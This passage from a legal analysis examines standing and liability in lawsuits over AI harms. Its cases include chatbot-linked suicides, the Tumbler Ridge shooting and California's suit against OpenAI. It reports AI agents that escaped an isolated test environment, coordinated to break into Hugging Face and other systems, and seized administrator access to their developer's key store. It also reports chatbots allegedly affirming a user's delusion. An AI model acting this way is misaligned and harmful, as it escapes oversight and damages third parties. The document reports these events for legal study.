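Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the ruling, which rests on standing. Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that speculative fear is not an injury. Even if it were, they would have ruled against him because CERN had built the collider and ran it, so the destruction of the Earth would not be traceable to an American agency's failure to write a report. The court also could not give him any relief, since he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit and the court had no power over it.

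The Ninth Circuit required a "credible threat of harm", a test it had applied generously to farmers who feared salty irrigation water. But Wagner failed because he offered no evidence from which a judge could estimate how likely the harm was, and the severity of the harm he feared did not make up for that.

### Why one suit worked

The potato experiment could not lawfully proceed without NIH's approval, and a court in Washington could order NIH to withhold that approval until it had completed an environmental review. The university was also a party to the case. In the collider suit, CERN would have been free to ignore any review of black hole risks by the Department of Energy.

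The campaigners could also point to an omission that nobody disputed. Gillmor would have had to decide how large the American share of a foreign project must be for it to count as American before she could ask whether an assessment was missing. Although the two suits ended differently, neither group had shown that a disaster was likely, and the campaigners did not have to.

The plaintiffs benefited from suing before *Lujan*, which the Supreme Court decided seven years after the appeal. Today, a foundation in Washington that sued over a Californian field would have to show a personal stake. A neighboring potato grower could show one fairly easily, like the neighbor of the planned dam in Justice Scalia's example.

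Hunt, much like Wagner, could not show that a federal agency had skipped an assessment, because OpenAI did not need an agency's approval to offer ChatGPT in Hawaii. American courts have power over OpenAI, so a suit against it is more promising than one against CERN, but the plaintiff must find some other law that the company has broken.

NEPA would be poorly suited to these suits even if a model did need federal approval. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant argued that restarting an undamaged reactor would harm their mental health by making them fear another accident. The Supreme Court held that NEPA covers effects that follow closely from a change in the physical environment, and that the fear of an accident is not such an effect. Under that test, a data center's use of a town's water would qualify, but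 fraud or political manipulation carried out with a model almost certainly would not.

### Small probabilities and large memberships

Wagner had no numerical estimate of the risk, but the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had one when it challenged an EPA rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule allowed farmers and other users 16.8 million pounds of new production and imports in 2005, despite an international ban. The damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, and a few more people would get skin cancer.

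NRDC sued on behalf of its members. An association can do this without being injured itself if it shows that at least one member could have sued, that the case relates to its purposes, and that the members do not need to take part individually. The parties disputed whether any member faced a large enough risk.

In March 2006 the appeals court in Washington found the yearly risk trivial and dismissed the case. Five months later the same judges reversed themselves. EPA's own expert had told them that a yearly figure was not practical and that the risk should be counted over a lifetime. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer was 1 in 129,000 by EPA's estimate, and 1 in 200,000 according to an expert for the pesticide industry. NRDC had nearly half a million members. The calculation is:

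expected injuries = number of members × added risk per member

Among 500,000 members, the industry's risk figure gives 2.5 expected cancers and EPA's gives 3.9. The court inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough for standing. If the members' risks are independent, the probability that at least one will fall ill is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the added risk to each member and n is the number of members. That is about 92 per cent on the industry's figure and 98 per cent on EPA's, although nobody could say which member would fall ill.

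NRDC then lost the case because it relied on agreements the treaty's member countries had reached after ratification, and the court held that these were not enforceable American law.

The next year the same appeals court became much stricter. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected to a federal standard for the dashboard lights that warn drivers of underinflated tires. It said that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had made the standard too weak, so that more people would die in crashes. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who would later write the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion*, wrote in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007) that a plaintiff who relies on an increased risk must show both:

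- a substantial increase in the risk of harm;
- a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

Both parts of the test are necessary because either can mislead by itself. A rule that raised someone's risk from one in a billion to four in a billion would quadruple it and still leave it negligible. A driver's lifetime chance of being in some crash is high, but a warning light that comes on slightly late hardly changes it. Kavanaugh worried that almost any regulatory decision makes somebody marginally less safe, so a looser test would let judges supervise the whole government. The court invited Public Citizen to submit better statistics, found them inadequate in 2008, and dismissed the challenge.

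It is hard to see how a risk of 1 in 129,000 could pass this test, yet the 2006 ruling still stood. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) weakened it further. The Sierra Club argued that, with some 700,000 members, it was statistically bound to have some who would visit forests affected by a Forest Service rule. Five justices rejected this argument and required the group to identify a member who would be harmed. NRDC could answer that the thinner ozone layer exposed all its members, so it could name any of them. But that member would have only a 1 in 129,000 chance of cancer, and the estimate of two to four cases among all its members would no longer help.

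### The same sum for an AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2.13 per cent among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and 12 per cent among AI specialists.

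On the lower figure, if a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of humanity at random, each person's risk of dying in it would be 0.0213 × 0.1, or about 1 in 470. That is about 275 times the skin cancer risk that EPA calculated. An association with 500,000 members could expect about 1,065 deaths among them, or 6,000 on the specialists' figure. These totals are rough, but far higher than NRDC's two to four. A catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, and many present members will have died of something else before 2100.

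The comparison is misleading, however, because the cancers would strike independently, whereas an AI catastrophe would strike everyone together. NRDC could be almost sure that some member would be hurt. On the superforecasters' estimate, there is a 98 per cent chance that no AI catastrophe happens. Adding members increases the expected number of deaths in a catastrophe but not the chance that any member dies in one.

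The 2006 opinion does not settle whether standing depended on each member's risk or on the near certainty that some member would be injured. The judges described the individual lifetime risk as sufficient, and in the next sentence they inferred that some members would get cancer. On the first reading, an AI plaintiff with a risk of 1 in 470 should have standing. On the second, the chance that the association had an injured member would be 2 per cent instead of 98 per cent. *Summers* favors the first reading because it stops a group from relying on unidentified members, but *Public Citizen* requires a high individual risk. A court could reasonably call 1 in 470 substantial when the harm is death.

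The plaintiff would also have to prove the figure. In the ozone case, both sides relied on one quantitative model, built by EPA's expert, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5. The estimates of the two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of more than five. Both groups were judging unprecedented events before ChatGPT was released, and a defendant would ask the judge to exclude their estimates as unreliable expert evidence. The 2026 incidents are better evidence for a plaintiff, but a record of agents breaking into computer systems does not establish how often such break-ins will lead to mass death.

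Even a perfect estimate would cover the danger from all AI, by all developers, over many decades. In a suit against one company over one model, only the risk added by that release is relevant. If the release accounted for a thousandth of the total, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, each member's risk would fall to about 1 in 470,000, which is smaller than either figure in the ozone case. The expected number of deaths among the association's members would still be about one, but the chance that the release would kill any member would be about 1 in 47,000. The true share might be much larger for the most capable model on the market, or close to zero if a rival was about to release an equivalent one.

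A suit against the whole industry, like the four nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, avoids some of this division. NRDC did not face this problem because it was suing over emissions from a pesticide, and EPA's permission covered every user of that pesticide.

### When everyone is a victim

Defendants in these cases often argue that a danger to the whole public is a matter for the political branches, not the courts. *FEC v. Akins* (1998) is the best authority against them. A group of voters had asked the Federal Election Commission to classify AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, as a political committee, which would have forced it to disclose its donors and spending. When the commission refused, the voters sued. The commission objected that every voter lacked the same information, but the Supreme Court held that the group could still sue.

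Six justices held that the voters had standing. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that courts turn away widely shared harms when they are also abstract, such as harm to the general interest in seeing the law obeyed. A concrete harm, such as injury in a mass accident or poisoning, counts even if many people suffer it, he wrote. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the voters had suffered the same undifferentiated loss as everyone else and that the president should answer for it at elections.

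Death in an AI catastrophe would be a concrete injury, so the ruling supports Justice Kennedy's view in *Lujan* that a large number of victims does not bar a suit. Hunt's difficulty was different, because he had not connected the harms he feared to his own life. *Akins* does not address probability, though, because the voters were already missing the information when they sued.

Their case also suggests a more modest suit, over access to information. If a statute entitles the public to particular information about a model, a person who is refused it may already have an injury, without proving that a disaster is coming. *TransUnion* limits this route, because the Court expected plaintiffs who complained of missing information to show that its absence had some further effect on them. The voters in *Akins* could say that they needed the information to decide how to vote.

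### Who should decide how much risk is enough

In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Ernest Young argue that courts have been asking the wrong question about small probabilities. They point out that the Constitution doesn't specify how likely an injury must be, and that judges are bad at estimating the likelihood. They also note that the probability depends on how the injury is described. Someone whose data a company has leaked may face only a remote chance of identity theft. But if the law treats exposure to that chance as a wrong in itself, the injury is certain because it has already happened.

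They would therefore have judges ask who is entitled to decide that a risk is large enough. The answer usually lies in the law under which the plaintiff is suing, within fairly modest constitutional limits. They would apply *Clapper* only when nobody knows whether the conduct has reached the plaintiff, as with secret surveillance. Courts would decide whether a harm is near enough under ripeness doctrine, and would address worries about sweeping orders under the law on injunctions.

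This approach explains the bacteria case well. Congress had decided in NEPA that an unstudied risk to the environment justified a lawsuit, so the judges did not have to estimate how risky the bacteria were. The collider suit would still have failed, but because NEPA did not cover the project, as Gillmor held, rather than because the fear was speculative, as the Ninth Circuit held. Gillmor's reason is more useful to later plaintiffs because they can learn from it what kind of federal involvement would have been enough.

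The change would have been larger for Hunt, because the court would have had to decide whether Hawaii's public nuisance law protects people from a harm that has not yet occurred, a question it left open. He might well have lost on that question too, but he and other residents would have learned what the state's law requires.

The main objection to the proposal is *TransUnion*, in which the Supreme Court denied standing to some people to whom Congress had given a claim. Bradley and Young reply that lower courts have read the decision too broadly, but they accept that parts of their framework conflict with the Court's statements. Their suggestion that courts largely drop the imminence requirement is the hardest to reconcile with precedent, because the Court has repeated the requirement for decades and trial judges must apply it. This change would also help less in AI cases than in pollution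 cases, because environmental statutes specify in detail which risks an agency must study and for whose benefit, whereas a person who fears a new model often has only general tort law. A legislature could narrow the gap by defining which risks from a model count as an injury and who may sue over them, though a federal judge could still require proof of concrete harm.

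## People and companies already harmed by AI systems

People whom an AI system has already harmed do not have to prove that a danger is near. A death, an injury or a financial loss is a concrete harm, and damages can partly make up for it. The harm must still be traceable to the defendant, but this test is looser than the causation test for winning the case. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court said that standing does not require proximate cause, the close connection between conduct and injury that most damages claims demand. A developer therefore gains little by disputing standing and will usually argue that it owed the victim no duty of care, that its system did not cause the harm, or that another person did.

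These suits have become common. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private complaints against OpenAI from one week in October, alongside eight from states.

### Parents of users who died

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, started using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play fictional characters, in April 2023. He grew attached to a chatbot modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the federal court in Orlando. According to The Dispatch, her claims included negligence, wrongful death, unfair trade practices and strict product liability, which makes a seller liable for a defective product even if it took care. Garcia wanted damages and for the company to stop training its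 models on her son's data.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The main dispute was whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have generally not applied product liability to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia complained of defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app, but a chatbot's habit of flattering its user is harder to classify because it is both a design choice and a way of talking.

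Conway also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to call that output speech at that early stage. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported.

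The ruling took Garcia's allegations as true, so it did not establish that the chatbot had caused her son's death. Law professor Eric Goldman suggested in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). They did not disclose the terms. Conway closed Garcia's case by an order of 7 January, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*, so no court will decide in her case whether the chatbot caused his death.

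*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. They want damages and an order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm.

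In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI disputed causation. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using the chatbot for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents can reply that a company must expect teenagers to ignore its terms, and that recommending a helpline does little to prevent harm if the chatbot then carries on with the conversation.

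In the latest reported ruling that affects the case, on 3 February 2026, the court coordinated it with similar suits in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) so that one judge can handle them together. The ruling is procedural and does not decide who is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 suits, and by December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

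The judge will have to decide several disputes that Garcia's settlement left unresolved. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, though the families could still sue for negligence. Four of the families also rely on the state's law against assisting suicide to prove negligence. That law requires deliberate help, and it is hard to say who acted deliberately when a chatbot wrote the messages.

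Users who survived face another obstacle, because product liability law may not cover psychological harm. Three of the first eight coordinated suits did not involve a death, and the plaintiffs in those suits blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, cites a December 2025 ruling in which a federal judge dismissed gambling addiction claims because New York's product liability law requires physical injury. That ruling does not bind California courts, but it shows that a person can have a real injury that gives them standing and still lose because their claim doesn't cover that kind of harm.

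### Victims of another person's use

The Tumbler Ridge cases concern a ChatGPT user's attack on other people rather than a user's self-harm. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her account for gun violence in June 2025. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

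Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their relatives filed seven suits in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The cases are in federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence for not alerting the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They allege that the company's safety team recommended a referral to the police and that executives overruled it to protect the company's image. OpenAI denies that account of its decision. British Columbia has also sued the company for negligence and an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

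A wounded child has clearly suffered an injury, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI owed her any protection from Van Rootselaar. American law does not usually require one person to protect another from a third. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

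The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's reviewers were in a similar position once they had read the conversations. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist and had no identifiable victim to warn. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that the company banned the account over talk of attacking a famous mall. A threat against a mall does not point to a particular school, but it would have given the police a reason to visit Van Rootselaar, and the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not alert them.

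Even without a duty to warn, a company can be liable for its own conduct if it made a danger worse, and the plaintiffs say the chatbot helped plan the attack. The shooter's crime does not automatically relieve the company of responsibility, since courts often hold a careless defendant liable when the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against social media companies over a terrorist attack because they had not knowingly taken part in it. The alleged review of Van Rootselaar's messages gives these plaintiffs more evidence that the company knew of the danger, but that knowledge alone does not show that it helped with the attack.

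A judge may let separate lawsuits proceed over the deaths of a user and a victim, even when both died in one event. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue because proof that the chatbot caused Adams's death would not necessarily prove that it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

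In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the parties have so far argued mainly about where to hold the trial. The location matters considerably because Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia would be better placed to hear them. The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

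In the latest reported ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs with narrow redactions. OpenAI had argued that a federal privacy statute for electronic communications protected the logs, but she found that the company had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Gmail users in *Thele v. Google* lost partly because they could not say what the AI tool had done with their data, a difficulty the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs avoid by having the logs.

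### Damages for the past, an order for the future

Many of these plaintiffs want changes to the product as well as damages. In federal court that requires separate proof, because of a case about the Los Angeles police. In 1976 officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out taillight. Lyons said that he did not resist and that an officer put him in a chokehold until he passed out, damaging his larynx. He sued for damages and for an injunction against chokeholds except where a suspect threatened death or serious injury.

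In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Adolph Lyons, whom police had choked, could not seek an injunction restricting police chokeholds. Having been choked once did not show a "real and immediate threat" that he would be choked again. Justice Byron White wrote that Lyons would have to show that he would encounter the police again, and either that all officers in the city always choked the people they met or that the city had authorized them to do so. His damages claim could go ahead. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the city could keep its policy indefinitely as long as it was willing to pay the victims.

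Marshall's objection applies to a wealthy AI developer too. The rule is particularly hard on bereaved families, because the person the product harmed can't be harmed again. Garcia's request about her son's data fit the rule better than a request for age checks would have, because she said the company was still using the data. The Tumbler Ridge survivors would struggle to get an order about police referrals, because their attacker is dead and they would have to show that another user was likely to attack them.

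Someone who still uses the product has a better chance, but continued use is not always enough. In *Thele* the plaintiffs could switch off the feature they objected to. A person who knows that a chatbot is dangerous and could easily give it up will hear a similar answer. Three kinds of continued use seem more likely to satisfy a judge:

- The plaintiff can't avoid the system, for example because an employer requires it or a hospital uses it on patients.
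- The plaintiff wants to use the product but can't rely on what the company says about it. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018) the Ninth Circuit let a woman seek an injunction over wipes wrongly sold, she said, as flushable. She wanted to buy them again but had no way to trust the label.
- The harm itself makes the plaintiff likely to return. In *Honig v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to assume that a disabled student would avoid the misconduct that had led his school to try to expel him, because he could not control it.

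*Honig* could help a user whose injury is dependence on a chatbot. But the case concerned whether a live dispute had ended, and courts are more lenient on that question than on whether the plaintiff had standing when the suit began. A company can weaken such a claim by changing its product. Character.AI, for example, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025. If a company makes such a change after being sued, however, it must show that the old practice will not return.

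Someone harmed by another person's use of an AI system may have the strongest case for an injunction if that user is alive and still has access. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that a former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). An identifiable man with a record of harassing a particular person is a much more definite threat than the one Lyons described.

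*Lyons* does not bind state courts, which partly explains why so many families sue there. Kristie Carrier, who lost her child Alice, wants San Francisco Superior Court to require OpenAI to add safeguards by default, according to Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*. Federal law generally stops a defendant sued in its home state's courts from moving the case to federal court merely because the plaintiff lives in another state. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so it could not move the case this way, though it probably could have if Hunt had sued in a Hawaii court.

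### Companies whose systems an agent entered

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, could show a past loss and perhaps that it is likely to happen again. Its most obvious claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. The act is a criminal law, but it also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction.

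The plaintiff must show one of five kinds of harm, which include physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. Companies usually rely on another, losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss covers the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system, so staff time can be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit counted the hours Facebook's employees had spent responding to a company that kept entering its site after a warning to stop. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 actions by the agents, so its losses should easily exceed $5,000. An organization whose website an agent merely probed might not meet the threshold, and a user whose private pictures leaked would not if distress were the only consequence.

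Intent is a much greater obstacle. The provisions that best fit a break-in apply to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, and Congress wrote them for human hackers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a self-copying program that disabled computers across the early internet. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, which was the only intent the act then required. OpenAI can argue that it lacked even that intent, because it had set its agents to attack targets inside a test.

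A plaintiff could try to get around this in two ways. First, they could argue that the agent is like an employee, whose intentions the law often attributes to the employer. But the law has not recognised software as an employee, and a judge might not consider an agent's pursuit of a goal an intention. Second, they could try to prove that people at the company knew. Courts accept willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, but the Supreme Court defined it narrowly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, so recklessness is not enough. Each new incident makes it harder for a developer to say it thought an escape unlikely, so the victim of a later attack would have a better claim than the victim of an early one.

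The act also bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software. A developer would argue that this covers claims over an agent that leaves its test environment without instructions. The clause seems a strong defense if the plaintiff can prove only carelessness, though it would not protect a company that knew what its agents were doing.

Ordinary negligence law does not require intent, but it may not cover purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company, because they had suffered no injury to people or property. A hacked company that had only paid for an investigation might face the same objection, unless it could persuade a judge that altered data or compromised servers count as damaged property.

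Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop cyber defenses and for full records of what the agents had done. He told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire to fight long lawsuits against the largest developers, according to a Russian account of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). It has two years to sue under the CFAA.

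IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* names other organisations that California says were affected, including the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. As of early December, there were no reports that any of them had sued. An organisation with a good claim may prefer to keep working with a company whose products it uses, and a small one may find that suing would cost more than it lost.

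### What California asks of private plaintiffs

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not itself hacked, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. It filed in San Francisco Superior Court and is seeking no damages, only an injunction against unauthorized computer access by OpenAI or its agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

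LASST says that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That statute has no $5,000 threshold, and it covers a person who knowingly "causes to be accessed" a computer without permission, which describes a developer's role better than the federal wording does. But only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under it, so LASST uses the alleged breach as the basis for a claim under the state's unfair competition law.

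Anyone could once sue under California's unfair competition law on behalf of the public. After some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A user who paid for a subscription after reading false safety claims could qualify. A user of the free version would find it harder, and a death is not in itself a loss of money or property. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes an unfair competition claim, but Carrier needs her other claims to recover damages, because a private plaintiff can obtain only an injunction and the return of money under this law. California's Supreme Court has confirmed that a private plaintiff who meets the loss requirement may seek an injunction that protects the general public, which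 *Lyons* would usually prevent in federal court.

LASST has a good precedent for counting the staff time and funds it diverted to responding to the attack as a loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could sue an insurer because it had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit. The last condition could be a problem for a group of lawyers, because their work on an incident may be hard to distinguish from preparing to sue over it. In federal court, LASST would face both *Clapper* and *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

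California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, and courts have usually required an injury different in kind from the public's, not just a worse one. In 1994 a state appeals court applied this rule and ruled against property owners who feared an explosion at a neighboring airport's fuel tanks. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe more than other people do is in a weaker position than those owners. Hugging Face could meet the requirement, because the agents entered its own servers. The four nonprofits that sued five developers in November will need to show that they suffered an injury the general public did not.

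If LASST gets past standing, it must still prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also cites a California law, AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. That law does not relieve LASST of proving knowledge, and it could not change the federal act's intent requirement. A defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

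The order LASST wants would raise the same difficulty, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization. After another escape, OpenAI could again say that it had not acted knowingly. A judge could find that less convincing from a company already under an injunction, and could punish a violation as contempt of court. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes that this threat would lead OpenAI and other developers to change how they build and test their agents.

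## A state sues over unsafe testing: California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how it develops and tests its models. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first state suit specifically over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents. The best-known attack came from experimental models, so Bonta is using general business and nuisance law to challenge OpenAI's conduct before release. He can also seek a court order to prevent future harm.

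### From the intrusion to the complaint

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with advanced hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

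On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) accuses OpenAI of running the test without its usual filters against dangerous hacking and of failing to confirm that the environment was isolated. The coalition asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the work was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI was free to refuse the request.

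Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. California law lets the attorney general demand records before suing and ask a judge to enforce the demand. This is a considerable advantage over private plaintiffs such as the Gmail users in *Thele v. Google*, who had no way to find out before suing what the AI tool had read.

Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. On 25 September, the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models. California says the pause ended on 1 October, the day after the subpoena.

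Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta was still promoting the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. By early December there were no reports that OpenAI had formally answered in court or that the court had made any ruling, so California's factual claims remain allegations.

### The two claims

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names "the People of the State of California" as plaintiff. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit; OpenAI Group PBC, the business the nonprofit controls; and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. Attorney General Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance rules, rather than on SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI.

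The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and a practice need only be one of the three to violate it. California's allegations under this law fall into two groups.

One group of claims concerns what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public models. The state also says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI also allegedly failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities. To prove fraud under this law, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that any customer believed the statements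 and lost money.

The other group concerns what the agents did. California says they entered other people's systems without permission. The alleged victims include Hugging Face, RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and the German site DseWiki, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Agents also allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. In another incident they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Some reached other organizations' employee records, which held names, birth dates and addresses.

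To show that these break-ins were "unlawful", the state would have to point to another law that they violated. If it relies on a hacking statute, it will have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, the same difficulty that LASST faces. The state could avoid this difficulty by calling the break-ins "unfair", which doesn't require a breach of another law. But California courts have never settled on one test of unfairness, and some judges weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness.

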